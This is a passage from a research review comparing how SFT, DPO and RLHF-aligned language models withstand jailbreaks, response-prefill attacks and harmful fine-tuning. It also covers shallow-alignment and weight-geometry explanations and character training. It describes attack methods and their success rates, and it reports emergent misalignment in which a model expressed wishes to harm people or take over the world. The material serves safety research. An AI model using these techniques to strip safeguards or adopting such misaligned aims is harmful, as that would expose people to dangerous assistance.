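| DistilLlama2 7B | SFT on responses from Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.2% | 40 or more |
| Saferpaca 7B | SFT on general instructions plus 2,000 safety examples | 2.1% | 40 or more |
| SelfAlign 7B | SFT on examples a model wrote from human guidelines | 4.8% | 40 or more |
| Vicuna 7B | SFT on responses from a larger aligned model | 12.0% | 40 or more |

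(The rates without an attack are averages over five test sets and come from the 2024 preprint of the paper.)

Longer searches didn't always help. Most ran for up to 24 hours, and the average search took about 1,730 steps. On Llama 2 13B Chat, three such searches raised the ASR by an average of 4 percentage points. Two of the three triggers got no harmful responses, so the third must have worked on three of the 25 requests.

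DistilLlama2 started from the same pretrained model as Llama 2 7B Chat and was trained to copy the Chat model's responses. It refuses plain requests almost as reliably as the Chat model, so an ordinary refusal test would have shown little difference between them, but it broke within the first 100 steps of fine-tuning.

### Method or effort?

The two groups differ in how much safety work they received as well as in training method. Several of the preference-trained models had been through extensive red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find weaknesses for its developer to fix. Saferpaca was trained on 2,000 safety examples, and DistilLlama2 on conversations that people had shared online, which presumably included few determined attacks. Starling is some evidence that safety work alone doesn't explain the difference in results, since it began as an academic project at Berkeley rather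 than as a large company's product.

In their study's only comparison that isolates the training method, Meade and colleagues trained one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with SFT and another with DPO, both on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The attack broke the DPO copy as quickly as the SFT copy and raised its ASR by a similar amount. The researchers suspect, perhaps correctly, that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly.

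In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) applied DPO to a public SFT model and tested it before and after with plain harmful requests and ten kinds of prompt attack. DPO cut the average ASR from 40.1% to 28.4% on 100 AdvBench requests, but only from 44.5% to 42.0% on HarmBench, where five of the ten attacks worked better after DPO. On AdvBench, the same kind of trigger search that Meade and colleagues used succeeded on 80% of requests before DPO and 47% after. The model improved but was still far less resistant than Llama 2. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the DPO model had more training on more data.

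In the Tulu 3 results from Ehghaghi and colleagues, by contrast, the SFT checkpoint was harder to break than the DPO checkpoint under all three kinds of prompt attack, although one result was borderline.

Together, these comparisons suggest that preference training alone gives a modest benefit at best. Llama 2's near-immunity in the trigger tests probably owes more to Meta's safety data and red-teaming than to preference training. No one has tested this by giving an SFT model the same amount of hostile data.

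### Thirty-two newer models

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, ran a much larger test at Huawei, covering 32 open models from 13 families. The models had 3 to 235 billion parameters and were released between September 2023 and December 2025. The five test sets included 56 jailbreak techniques, and the researchers added four attacks that use text imitating a model's own reasoning. They took each model's worst result on each test set and ranked the models by the average of those five results.

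The safest model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. All three write out their reasoning before they answer. The weakest families were the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, Mistral v0.3 and Seed-OSS.

The ranking doesn't show whether RLHF beats other methods, because Li and colleagues didn't sort the models by alignment method. They interpret the differences between families as signs of how much each company invested in safety. Some of their results fit this. For example, a Mistral model from December 2025 had an ASR 40.2% lower than the company's 2023 model. Investment is a plausible explanation, but the study didn't measure it, and the companies also used different safety data and training methods. In most families, the larger models were more vulnerable.

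The instruct and reasoning versions of Qwen3-Next share a pretrained model, but their different post-training left them with considerably different levels of safety. Reasoning versions were generally easier to break with ordinary jailbreaks. Part of this comes from the scoring, which counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is harmful. On one test set, Qwen3-32B had an attack success rate of 7.0% when it answered directly and 21.9% when it reasoned first. Counting only final answers lowers the second figure to 13.3%.

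Distillation, another form of benign fine-tuning, weakened safety more. DeepSeek used SFT to train existing models on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model, to make them better at hard problems. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, this training raised the ASR on AdvBench from 7.9% to 58.6% under an attack that adds misleading text to the end of the prompt.

The most effective attack was to write the opening of the model's response and let the model continue. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and some paid services also allow it. The text's position matters far more than its content. When models answered without reasoning first, the strongest version of the text raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by 5.0 percentage points when placed at the end of the user's prompt and by 41.4 points when placed at the start of the response. The larger increase was 3.4-fold, which implies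 a rise from about 17% to about 59%. For Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the ASR rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

This fits the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described, where safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. DPO also did worse than SFT against this attack in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, so preference training offers no obvious protection against it.

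Reasoning helped models resist the attack somewhat. Among models that reasoned before answering, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by an average of 34.6 points, and some models recovered by reconsidering the request partway through. Under the strongest version of the attack, GPT-OSS-120B had an ASR of 0% on AdvBench with full reasoning and 35.2% without it.

Li and colleagues also supplied the opening of the response on commercial models, all of which now have successors. On AdvBench, the ASR rose from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it stayed at 0.2% for GPT-5.2. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives different figures for Gemini 3 Pro, which match the table's row for Gemini 3 Flash.) The Claude result is good evidence of resistance in the model or its service, because Anthropic's interface let users write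 the start of a response. The GPT-5.2 result is harder to interpret because the researchers adapted Claude's message format for it, and OpenAI's service may not have treated the text as the start of the model's response.

### A statistical argument from 2024

Su and colleagues tried to show mathematically that safety training can't prevent jailbreaks. Their argument predates most of the models above and is now mainly of historical interest, but it explains what preference training doesn't remove.

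They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a particular weapon, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. For each harmful concept, the model spreads its probability over $n$ possible responses, of which $|E_h|$ are harmful. A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of the harmful responses reaches a small threshold $p$, since an attacker who asks about $1/p$ times can then expect one harmful response. Rewording the query shifts the probabilities by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Under these assumptions, the chance that a successful prompt exists is at least

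$$1-\gamma_s\big(1-\Phi(a_\varepsilon)\big),\qquad a_\varepsilon=a+\sqrt{n-1}\,\varepsilon,\qquad a\asymp\frac{|E_h|-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows, and $\asymp$ means "of the order of". $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly alignment training concentrates models in the region too safe for the attacker to reach, compared with spreading them evenly over all possibilities.

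Suppose there are 1,001 possible responses, 100 of them harmful, and the threshold is 1%. Then $a$ is about 28, $\Phi$ is almost exactly 1, and the guaranteed chance of a jailbreak is almost 1 unless $\gamma_s$ is enormous. More harmful responses or a stronger attacker would raise that chance.

The theorem guarantees nothing when $\gamma_s$ is too large. Alignment training tries to put nearly all of the probability on safe responses, and with a thousand possible responses, that concentration can be many orders of magnitude greater than an even spread. The formula then gives a negative number. Su and colleagues state this condition, but they call their theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", which is stronger than what they proved. The theorem also takes the attacker's reach $\varepsilon$ as given, so only experiments can show how far real prompts can shift a real model.

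Their second argument needs less machinery. They blame RLHF's penalty for moving away from the SFT model, which keeps that model's harmful responses possible, and propose changing what the penalty compares. For a harmful prompt $x$, their version, E-RLHF, gives the reference model a safer prompt $x_s$. In their experiments, $x_s$ was the original prompt with a sentence in front asking for an ethical response. The same idea works in DPO, where the only change is to the ratio in the loss:

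$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_s)}.$$

The model in training still receives the harmful prompt, but the penalty now pulls it toward the reference model's response to the safer prompt. In the earlier example, a harmful answer still appeared about once in 15,000 responses after RLHF. If the added sentence makes the reference model ten times less likely to give that answer, the final rate falls to about one in 150,000, so the change reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

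In the DPO experiment, the change lowered the average ASR from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench. On HarmBench, it did better than ordinary DPO against every attack. It scored 6.6 on a test of conversational quality, slightly below ordinary DPO (6.8) but above the SFT model (6.3). Adding the sentence to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe. Even with the improvement, more than a third of the HarmBench attempts succeeded, so the model was still far from robust.

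Many other changes to the training objective have followed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) enforces safety with a fixed penalty, and human reviewers found that the resulting model refused jailbreak prompts more consistently than one trained with the earlier Safe-RLHF method. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) adds training in reasoning about safety and compares its method with SFT, DPO and others on 20 kinds of jailbreak. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests another variant against four existing ones.

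Recent papers have also compared the basic methods, but keeping everything else equal remains difficult. *SafeEvo* (2026) uses refusals as the data for SFT and preference pairs from a different dataset for DPO, so its results can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) tested whether too little computation had put SFT at a disadvantage. More computation did not improve SFT's balance between safety and needless refusals, and the learning rate mattered more.

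### Prompt resistance and fine-tuning resistance

A prompt attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it works only if it finds an input that makes the model produce a harmful response as it is. Training on many hostile prompts can make such inputs rare. But the objectives of SFT, RLHF and DPO don't reward a model for having weights that are hard to change, so a developer could make a model much more resistant to prompt attacks without making it any more resistant to fine-tuning.

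Llama 2 7B Chat clearly withstood a prompt attack better than fine-tuning. A hundred steps of trigger search did not raise its attack success rate, but fine-tuning on ten harmful examples broke its safeguards in Gong and colleagues' LoRA attack. The two experiments used different requests and judges, but that can't explain so large a difference.

The GPT-OSS models came first and third in the ranking of 32, but further training easily removes their refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave GPT-OSS additional reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. With only mild adjustment of the training settings, refusals fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its general abilities.

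Few studies have tested the same models against both prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks. In the best of them, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested nine versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests, and one was trained to comply with everything. They used five prompt attacks and several fine-tuning attacks with 16 or 64 harmful examples. They found no clear correlation between a model's resistance to the best prompt attack and its resistance to the best fine-tuning attack. For all eight safety-trained models, fine-tuning did at least as much damage as the best prompt attack.

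Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and success at tampering with a model's weights or activations did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. The compliant model may have inflated this correlation, because it already answered harmful requests and so had little room to get worse under any attack.

Che and colleagues have more data on a related problem, unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Across 65 checkpoints, the success rates of different prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97) but more weakly with those of tampering attacks. Fine-tuning on harmless text was an exception, and its effects correlated fairly well with those of prompt attacks. In the checkpoint with the best overall score, an evaluator who tried only prompts would have thought the knowledge was gone, because they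 raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions only from 26% to 28%. Tampering raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

A simpler reason for the missing correlation is that models differ little after hostile fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues found that the worst-case harmfulness scores of all the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters fell between 0.86 and 0.90, which leaves almost no difference in fine-tuning resistance for prompt tests to predict. Trait training may be an exception, because Jagadeesh and colleagues reported that it improved resistance both to prompts that assign a hostile persona and to harmful fine-tuning.

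## Why do models aligned in different ways fail so alike?

SFT, DPO and RLHF probably fail alike because all three reward a model for beginning its response with a refusal and give it little reason to change anything else. This is the best supported of five explanations. The other four concern the shape of the model's weights, how the model routes harmful requests, its tendency to return to its pretrained behavior, and the similarity between safety data and later training data. Nearly all the evidence comes from SFT models or developers' finished chat models, so none of the five has been tested directly on RLHF alone.

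### Safety a few tokens deep

Starting a pretrained model's answer with a few words of refusal is enough to make the model look safe. Qi and colleagues gave the harmful requests in HEx-PHI to the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, and 68.6% of its responses were harmful. When they started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The model had learned in pretraining that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training therefore only has to make a refusal opening likely. Meta's aligned version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, began 96.1% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

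To see whether aligned models really take this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared them with their pretrained versions one token at a time. They took a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, and at each position $k$ computed

$$D_k=\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big].$$

$D_k$ measures how much the aligned and pretrained models' probabilities for the $k$-th token differ, given the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model's predictions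 are much the same as the pretrained model's.

SFT and RLHF lead to this shortcut for different reasons. In SFT, people don't naturally write examples that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, the reward model has almost no chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical version of the argument for SFT and DPO. In SFT, the push on the correct token's raw score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95. If a later word has a probability of 99%, because the refusal has already begun, the push is 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that later tokens contribute very little to training under either method if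 $p$ gets close to 1. In the Llama models they measured, however, $p$ levelled off at around 0.5, which would only roughly halve the push. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, similarly proves that in gradient-based alignment in general, the training signal vanishes after the point in a response where the harm is decided.

Qi and colleagues ran two experiments that test the idea better than the divergence curves do. In one, they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. This is how the ASR changed:

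| Attack | Original model | After training to recover |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 examples of obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Deeper training almost stopped the attacks that supply the opening of a response, and it prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. It helped much less against harmful fine-tuning, so shallowness can't be the whole reason that attack works.

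The other experiment kept the original model but changed the loss used for the later fine-tuning, so that it strongly limited changes to the first five tokens of a response and only weakly limited changes to the rest. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples then gave an ASR of 4.6% for Llama and 1.9% for Gemma, against 88.9% and 81.6% with the ordinary loss. The models still learned harmless tasks about as well as before. This is strong evidence that most of the refusals counted by the tests depend on the first few tokens. But the loss barely limited changes to later tokens, so an attacker who supplied the opening words might still get a harmful answer. The result also depended on small steps at the start of training. Without them, Llama's ASR was 29.1%.

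Small early steps also helped in ordinary fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmless dialogue summaries, its ASR rose to 23.4%, but only to 3.8% when they raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. They suspect that chat models assign too much probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which harmless datasets often leave out. The resulting large corrections to the first tokens could also disrupt refusals. With harmful examples, a gradual start made no difference, and the ASR was 89.4%.

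The main weakness of this account is that the divergence curve isn't specific to safety. Bach and colleagues found that it also declines along responses to harmless prompts, so post-training may change the opening of any answer more than the rest. Training can also change the curve. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but it trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before responding, and most of the divergence then falls around the decision. Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is the wrong target and that a model should instead learn to break off a harmful answer wherever it begins.

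### Curvature in the weights

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, examine why fine-tuning on harmless data such as school mathematics weakens a model's refusals. This is puzzling because earlier work had found that removing a particular 3% or so of a model's weights destroys its safety, which suggests that safety depends on a small part of the model that unrelated training should miss. For example, if safety depended on 100 directions (particular combinations of weight changes) in a model with 7 billion weights, a random update would put only about one part in 70 million of its squared length into those directions.

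Their answer is that fine-tuning may start out in a harmless direction and then curve into a sensitive one. For a small change in the weights $\Delta\theta$, the loss of a safety skill is approximately

$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's probabilities for the desired responses react to changes in its parameters in each direction. The theory requires three conditions. First, nearly all of the sensitivity in $F$ must lie in a few directions, each with a sharpness of at least $\lambda$. Second, the gradient $g$ of the fine-tuning loss must initially have almost no component in those directions. Third, $g$ must turn towards them as training proceeds, at a rate of at least $\gamma$.

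If $t$ is the training time and $\theta^*$ stands for the aligned model's weights, the path of fine-tuning begins

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+\dots$$

The first term is movement in the original direction, which misses the sensitive part of the model. The second is the effect of the turn, and it grows with the square of time. Damage grows with the square of the movement into the sensitive directions, so early in training it should grow at least as fast as the fourth power of time:

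$$\Delta u\;\ge\;c\,\lambda\,\gamma^2\,t^4,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Doubling the training time multiplies this amount by 16. If the damage followed the law exactly and was 0.001 after 10 updates, it would be 0.016 after 20 and 0.256 after 40. If the fine-tuning had pointed into the sensitive directions from the start, damage would grow with the square of time, from 0.001 to 0.004 and then 0.016. A fourth-power law could therefore explain why safety seems intact for a while and then suddenly collapses.

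Springer and colleagues make the demanding assumptions that the aligned model is already perfect at each safety skill (though they add that weaker conditions would do), that the losses are smooth, and that training moves in infinitely small steps. Their argument also seems to have a gap, because the error term in its estimate of the damage can grow with the cube of the total distance the weights have moved, which is roughly proportional to $t$. For small $t$, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the error could exceed the $t^4$ term that gives the law. The curving path is still a plausible mechanism, but the argument doesn't establish the exact rate.

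The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, which measures how far the weights had moved in sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the damaging datasets, such as bad medical advice, from the harmless ones. With LoRA, the score wasn't clearly related to harmfulness. Neither experiment measured the turning rate $\gamma$ or tested the fourth-power prediction. Their own figures contradict their claim that every fine-tuning run increased harmfulness. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on mathematics problems.

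### Requests that no longer lead to a refusal

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes, more specifically, that fine-tuning damages routing, the step that turns a model's internal representation of a request as harmful into a refusal. A fine-tuned model may still represent the request as harmful but fail to refuse it. The paper places routing in the last layers of the model. If this is right, a probe reading the earlier layers should still detect harmful requests after the model stops refusing them.

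They compared the Llama 3.1 version trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples with a copy of it that they had fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples. They used a technique called the logit lens, which reads each layer's internal state as if it were the last layer's, to see which words it made most likely. In the fine-tuned copy, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher, so the copy complied.

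They then copied internal states from the safe model into the damaged one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. This is weak evidence, because the final state determines the next token almost by itself, so copying it would work under nearly any theory. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative and does suggest that the late layers matter.

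The evidence from the weights is also ambiguous. In one part of the final layer, sharpness (the largest value in the Fisher matrix) rose 11.2-fold for refusals after the harmless fine-tuning, but only 1.2-fold for science questions. This measure of sharpness uses the gradient of the model's probability of refusing, which tends to grow whenever refusals become less likely. The sharpening might therefore be a symptom of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

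The recovery after only ten safety examples is the best reason to think that some of the safety training survives. Starting the response with an apology also cut the damaged copy's ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% with no further training, but this is weaker evidence, because Qi and colleagues got a similar effect from a pretrained model that had no safety training. A useful control would be to count how many safety examples such a model needs to refuse as reliably as the recovered one.

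The same study also tested a rival explanation called gradient conflict. On this view, a harmless dataset does damage because a few of its examples happen to push the weights in the same direction as harmful data would. The alternative is generic drift, where almost any fine-tuning disturbs refusals. The researchers used two published methods to rank Alpaca's examples by how much they conflict with safety, then fine-tuned on the 100 least conflicting ones or on 100 random ones:

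| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | ASR, random examples | Least conflicting, first ranking | Least conflicting, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instruct model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| SFT on 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| SFT on about 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Fine-tuning on even the least conflicting examples left every version with an attack success rate (ASR) above 50%, so the damage doesn't depend on a few bad examples. But avoiding conflict lowered the ASR by as much as 29 points, too large a difference for the results to be "comparable", the word used in the paper's introduction. In one of the six comparisons, the supposedly safer examples did more damage. Generic drift seems enough to break refusals, though conflict often makes the damage worse.

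All of this concerns harmless fine-tuning. An attacker who trains on harmful answers rewards compliance directly, and may change more than the last step.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that aligned models spring back towards their pretrained behaviour when they are trained further. They call this elasticity and attribute it to pretraining using far more text than alignment.

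Their theorem treats a language model as a program that compresses data, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small new dataset. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two. As the new dataset grows,

$$\frac{dc_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{dc_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

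The bars stand for the size of a dataset, and $\Theta$ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data gets worse roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem assumes that the model is trained on all three datasets together and gives more weight to the larger ones. In practice, developers train on them one after another, which gives the latest data far more influence than their size would. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

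In one experiment, researchers saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained each on responses written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which the researchers take as evidence that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier checkpoints may also have written more predictable text, which would itself lower the loss.

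In the other main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. More surprisingly, the models with more safety training started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Larger models and models with more pretraining also lost safety faster at first. The effect of size agrees with the poisoning experiments by Bowen and colleagues, where larger models generally lost more safety.

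The claim that more alignment data makes models more fragile is doubtful. It is hard to reconcile with the theorem, because in the spring comparison a larger alignment dataset is a stiffer spring, which should give way less. It also conflicts with *When Safety Routing Breaks*, where models trained on 10,000 extra safety examples held up better than those trained on 256, although 256 did worse than none. It is still plausible that models drift back towards pretraining.

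### Overlap between safety data and later data

The fifth explanation, proposed by Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, is that safety training wears off faster when the later training data resemble the safety data. They suspect that a model loses its safety training when that training covers only a narrow range of text and fine-tuning makes the model fit the same range differently.

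Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmless examples can greatly weaken a model's safety. Researchers grouped Alpaca's harmless examples by similarity and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a single group, made up of requests for lists. The model's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data and 75.0% for openly harmful examples.

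To test the effect of the safety data, they built their own chat models from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, using SFT on general conversations and on refusals. Some models got all 7,700 or so safety examples. Others got the 5,000 or 1,000 that were most or least similar to the data they would later train on. Similarity here means that a model without safety training represents the two texts in a similar way internally. These were the harmfulness rates after the later fine-tuning:

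| Safety data | After 100 harmful examples | After Alpaca (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 55.3% |
| 1,000, most similar | 76.7% | 48.3% |
| 1,000, least similar | 76.3% | 45.3% |
| 5,000, most similar | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| 5,000, least similar | 69.7% | 39.7% |
| All | 64.0% | 32.3% |

Hsiung and colleagues report that less similar safety data consistently gave more durable safety. That holds for the harmless data in the table, where the gap is three to five points. For the harmful data, the gap is close to zero with 1,000 examples and slightly reversed with 5,000. In the 13-billion-parameter version, less similar data did help against the harmful examples, cutting the rate from 80.7% to 76.3% with 5,000 safety examples and from 89.3% to 77.7% with 1,000. (About five points of the second gap existed before the attack.)

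The amount of safety data made a more consistent difference. The full set beat both selections of 5,000 in every column, and 5,000 beat 1,000. This is more evidence against the claim that extra safety training makes models easier to break. A company that sells fine-tuning could still use similarity to flag risky customer data, but an attacker with a hundred harmful examples will probably succeed whatever the safety data look like.

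### Should RLHF be any different?

Most of these accounts give no reason to expect RLHF itself to behave differently:

| Explanation | Expected difference between RLHF, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | None, unless one method trains the model to recover from harmful openings |
| Curvature | None, unless one method makes the sensitive directions less sharp or harder to reach |
| Routing | Little between SFT and DPO; unknown for RLHF with PPO |
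| Pull of pretraining | Depends on the amount of alignment data |
| Data overlap | Depends on the content of the alignment data |

Bach and colleagues explicitly predict no difference between alignment methods. They argue that SFT, RLHF and DPO all train a model token by token, and that this concentrates learning at the start of a response.

The last two explanations allow RLHF models to differ, but the cause would be their data. A company that runs RLHF on many varied prompts might get more durable safety than a laboratory that runs SFT on a thousand refusals, but it might get the same benefit from SFT on equally large and varied data.

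RLHF could have an advantage over other methods if the model sometimes began a harmful answer during training and earned a higher reward for stopping. The model would then get the recovery training that Qi and colleagues had to add deliberately. Ordinary RLHF provides little of this training because harmful openings soon become rare. A developer could supply the openings during training, but SFT and DPO could use them too.

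### What the KL penalty protects

RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model applies only during RLHF, so it doesn't protect safety from later changes. It leaves nothing in the finished weights that resists further training, and an attacker's loss doesn't include it.

The penalty also makes shallow safety cheap. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the responses that the new model actually writes:

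$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_{t}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

Suppose the reference model opens with a refusal 5% of the time, and RLHF raises this to 99%. If there are only two possible openings, the first token adds about 2.9 to the divergence. Both models continue a refusal in much the same way, so the remaining tokens add almost nothing. Teaching the model to recover from a harmful opening would add little to either the penalty or the average reward, because such openings now make up only 1% of responses. The objective therefore hardly encourages deeper safety, though the penalty doesn't prevent it.

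A similar penalty can protect a model if the developer applies it during later fine-tuning and uses the aligned model as the reference. Qi and colleagues used such a penalty, a constrained loss derived from the same sort of objective as RLHF's. With a weak constraint on every token, Llama's ASR was still 86.2% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. A strong constraint on every token cut the ASR to 0.5%, but with that constraint the model learned almost no mathematics, solving 2.1% of school problems compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they concentrated the constraint on the first five tokens, the ASR was 4.6% and the model could still learn to solve 37.4% of the problems.

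The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the prompts used to compute it. In Springer and colleagues' theory, the loss of safety is the divergence from the aligned model on safety prompts, which may be quite unlike the customer's data. A penalty computed only on mathematics problems keeps the model's answers to those problems close to the original, but its answers to harmful requests could still change. This may be part of the reason why KL-regularised fine-tuning gave no clear protection against jailbreaks in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own machines can add harmful prompts to the penalty and require its use, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the penalty out.

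## Does training character last longer than training refusals?

Training character may help a model's general good behaviour last longer, but there is little evidence that it protects refusals. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a model trained on beneficial traits kept far more of its general good behaviour after harmful fine-tuning than a comparison model. However, the comparison model had skipped a stage of training, so the traits may not explain the difference. In a more direct test that November, character training slowed the loss of refusals but didn't prevent it.

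It is reasonable to expect trained character to last longer than trained refusals. A trained refusal is a narrow behavior that depends heavily on the first few words of a response, so an attacker doesn't have to change much to remove it. A disposition such as honesty or concern for others affects how a model answers many ordinary questions. If a model refuses to help poison someone because of such a disposition, and not because the request resembles ones it learned to refuse, an attacker might have to change the disposition itself, which could take more training.

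### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, suggests why this might work. It argues that a pretrained model can imitate a huge range of characters, because predicting what people will write next requires some representation of their traits. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this theory, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

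They describe training examples as evidence about the Assistant. If we take this more literally than they do, and treat fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, the odds that the Assistant is a bad character $B$ and not a good character $G$ are

$$\log\frac{P(B\mid \text{data})}{P(G\mid \text{data})}=\log\frac{P(B)}{P(G)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,B)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,G)}.$$

The first term on the right is the odds before the attack, which character training tries to make very small. The sum is the evidence from $n$ fine-tuning examples, each with a prompt $x_i$ and a response $y_i$. If the odds start at one in a million and each harmful response is ten times as likely to come from $B$ as from $G$, six examples make the two characters equally likely. If better character training had started the odds at one in a trillion, it would take twelve. These numbers are invented and real fine-tuning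 is messier, but on this view a stronger character increases the number of harmful examples an attacker needs without making the model immune.

The best evidence for the theory is emergent misalignment. The model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. According to Marks and colleagues, this happens because someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The broad misbehaviour doesn't appear when the training prompts ask for insecure code. The theory predicts this too, since a well-meaning programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the examples are weak evidence about which character is writing.

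Some evidence also comes from the models' internal activations. Marks and colleagues describe a "toxic persona" feature that researchers found in GPT-4o, a pattern of activations that strongly controls emergent misalignment. It is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* followed up on this work and found that fine-tuning on bad advice also suppresses features tied to helpful, explanatory answers. Reactivating those features made the model behave better again.

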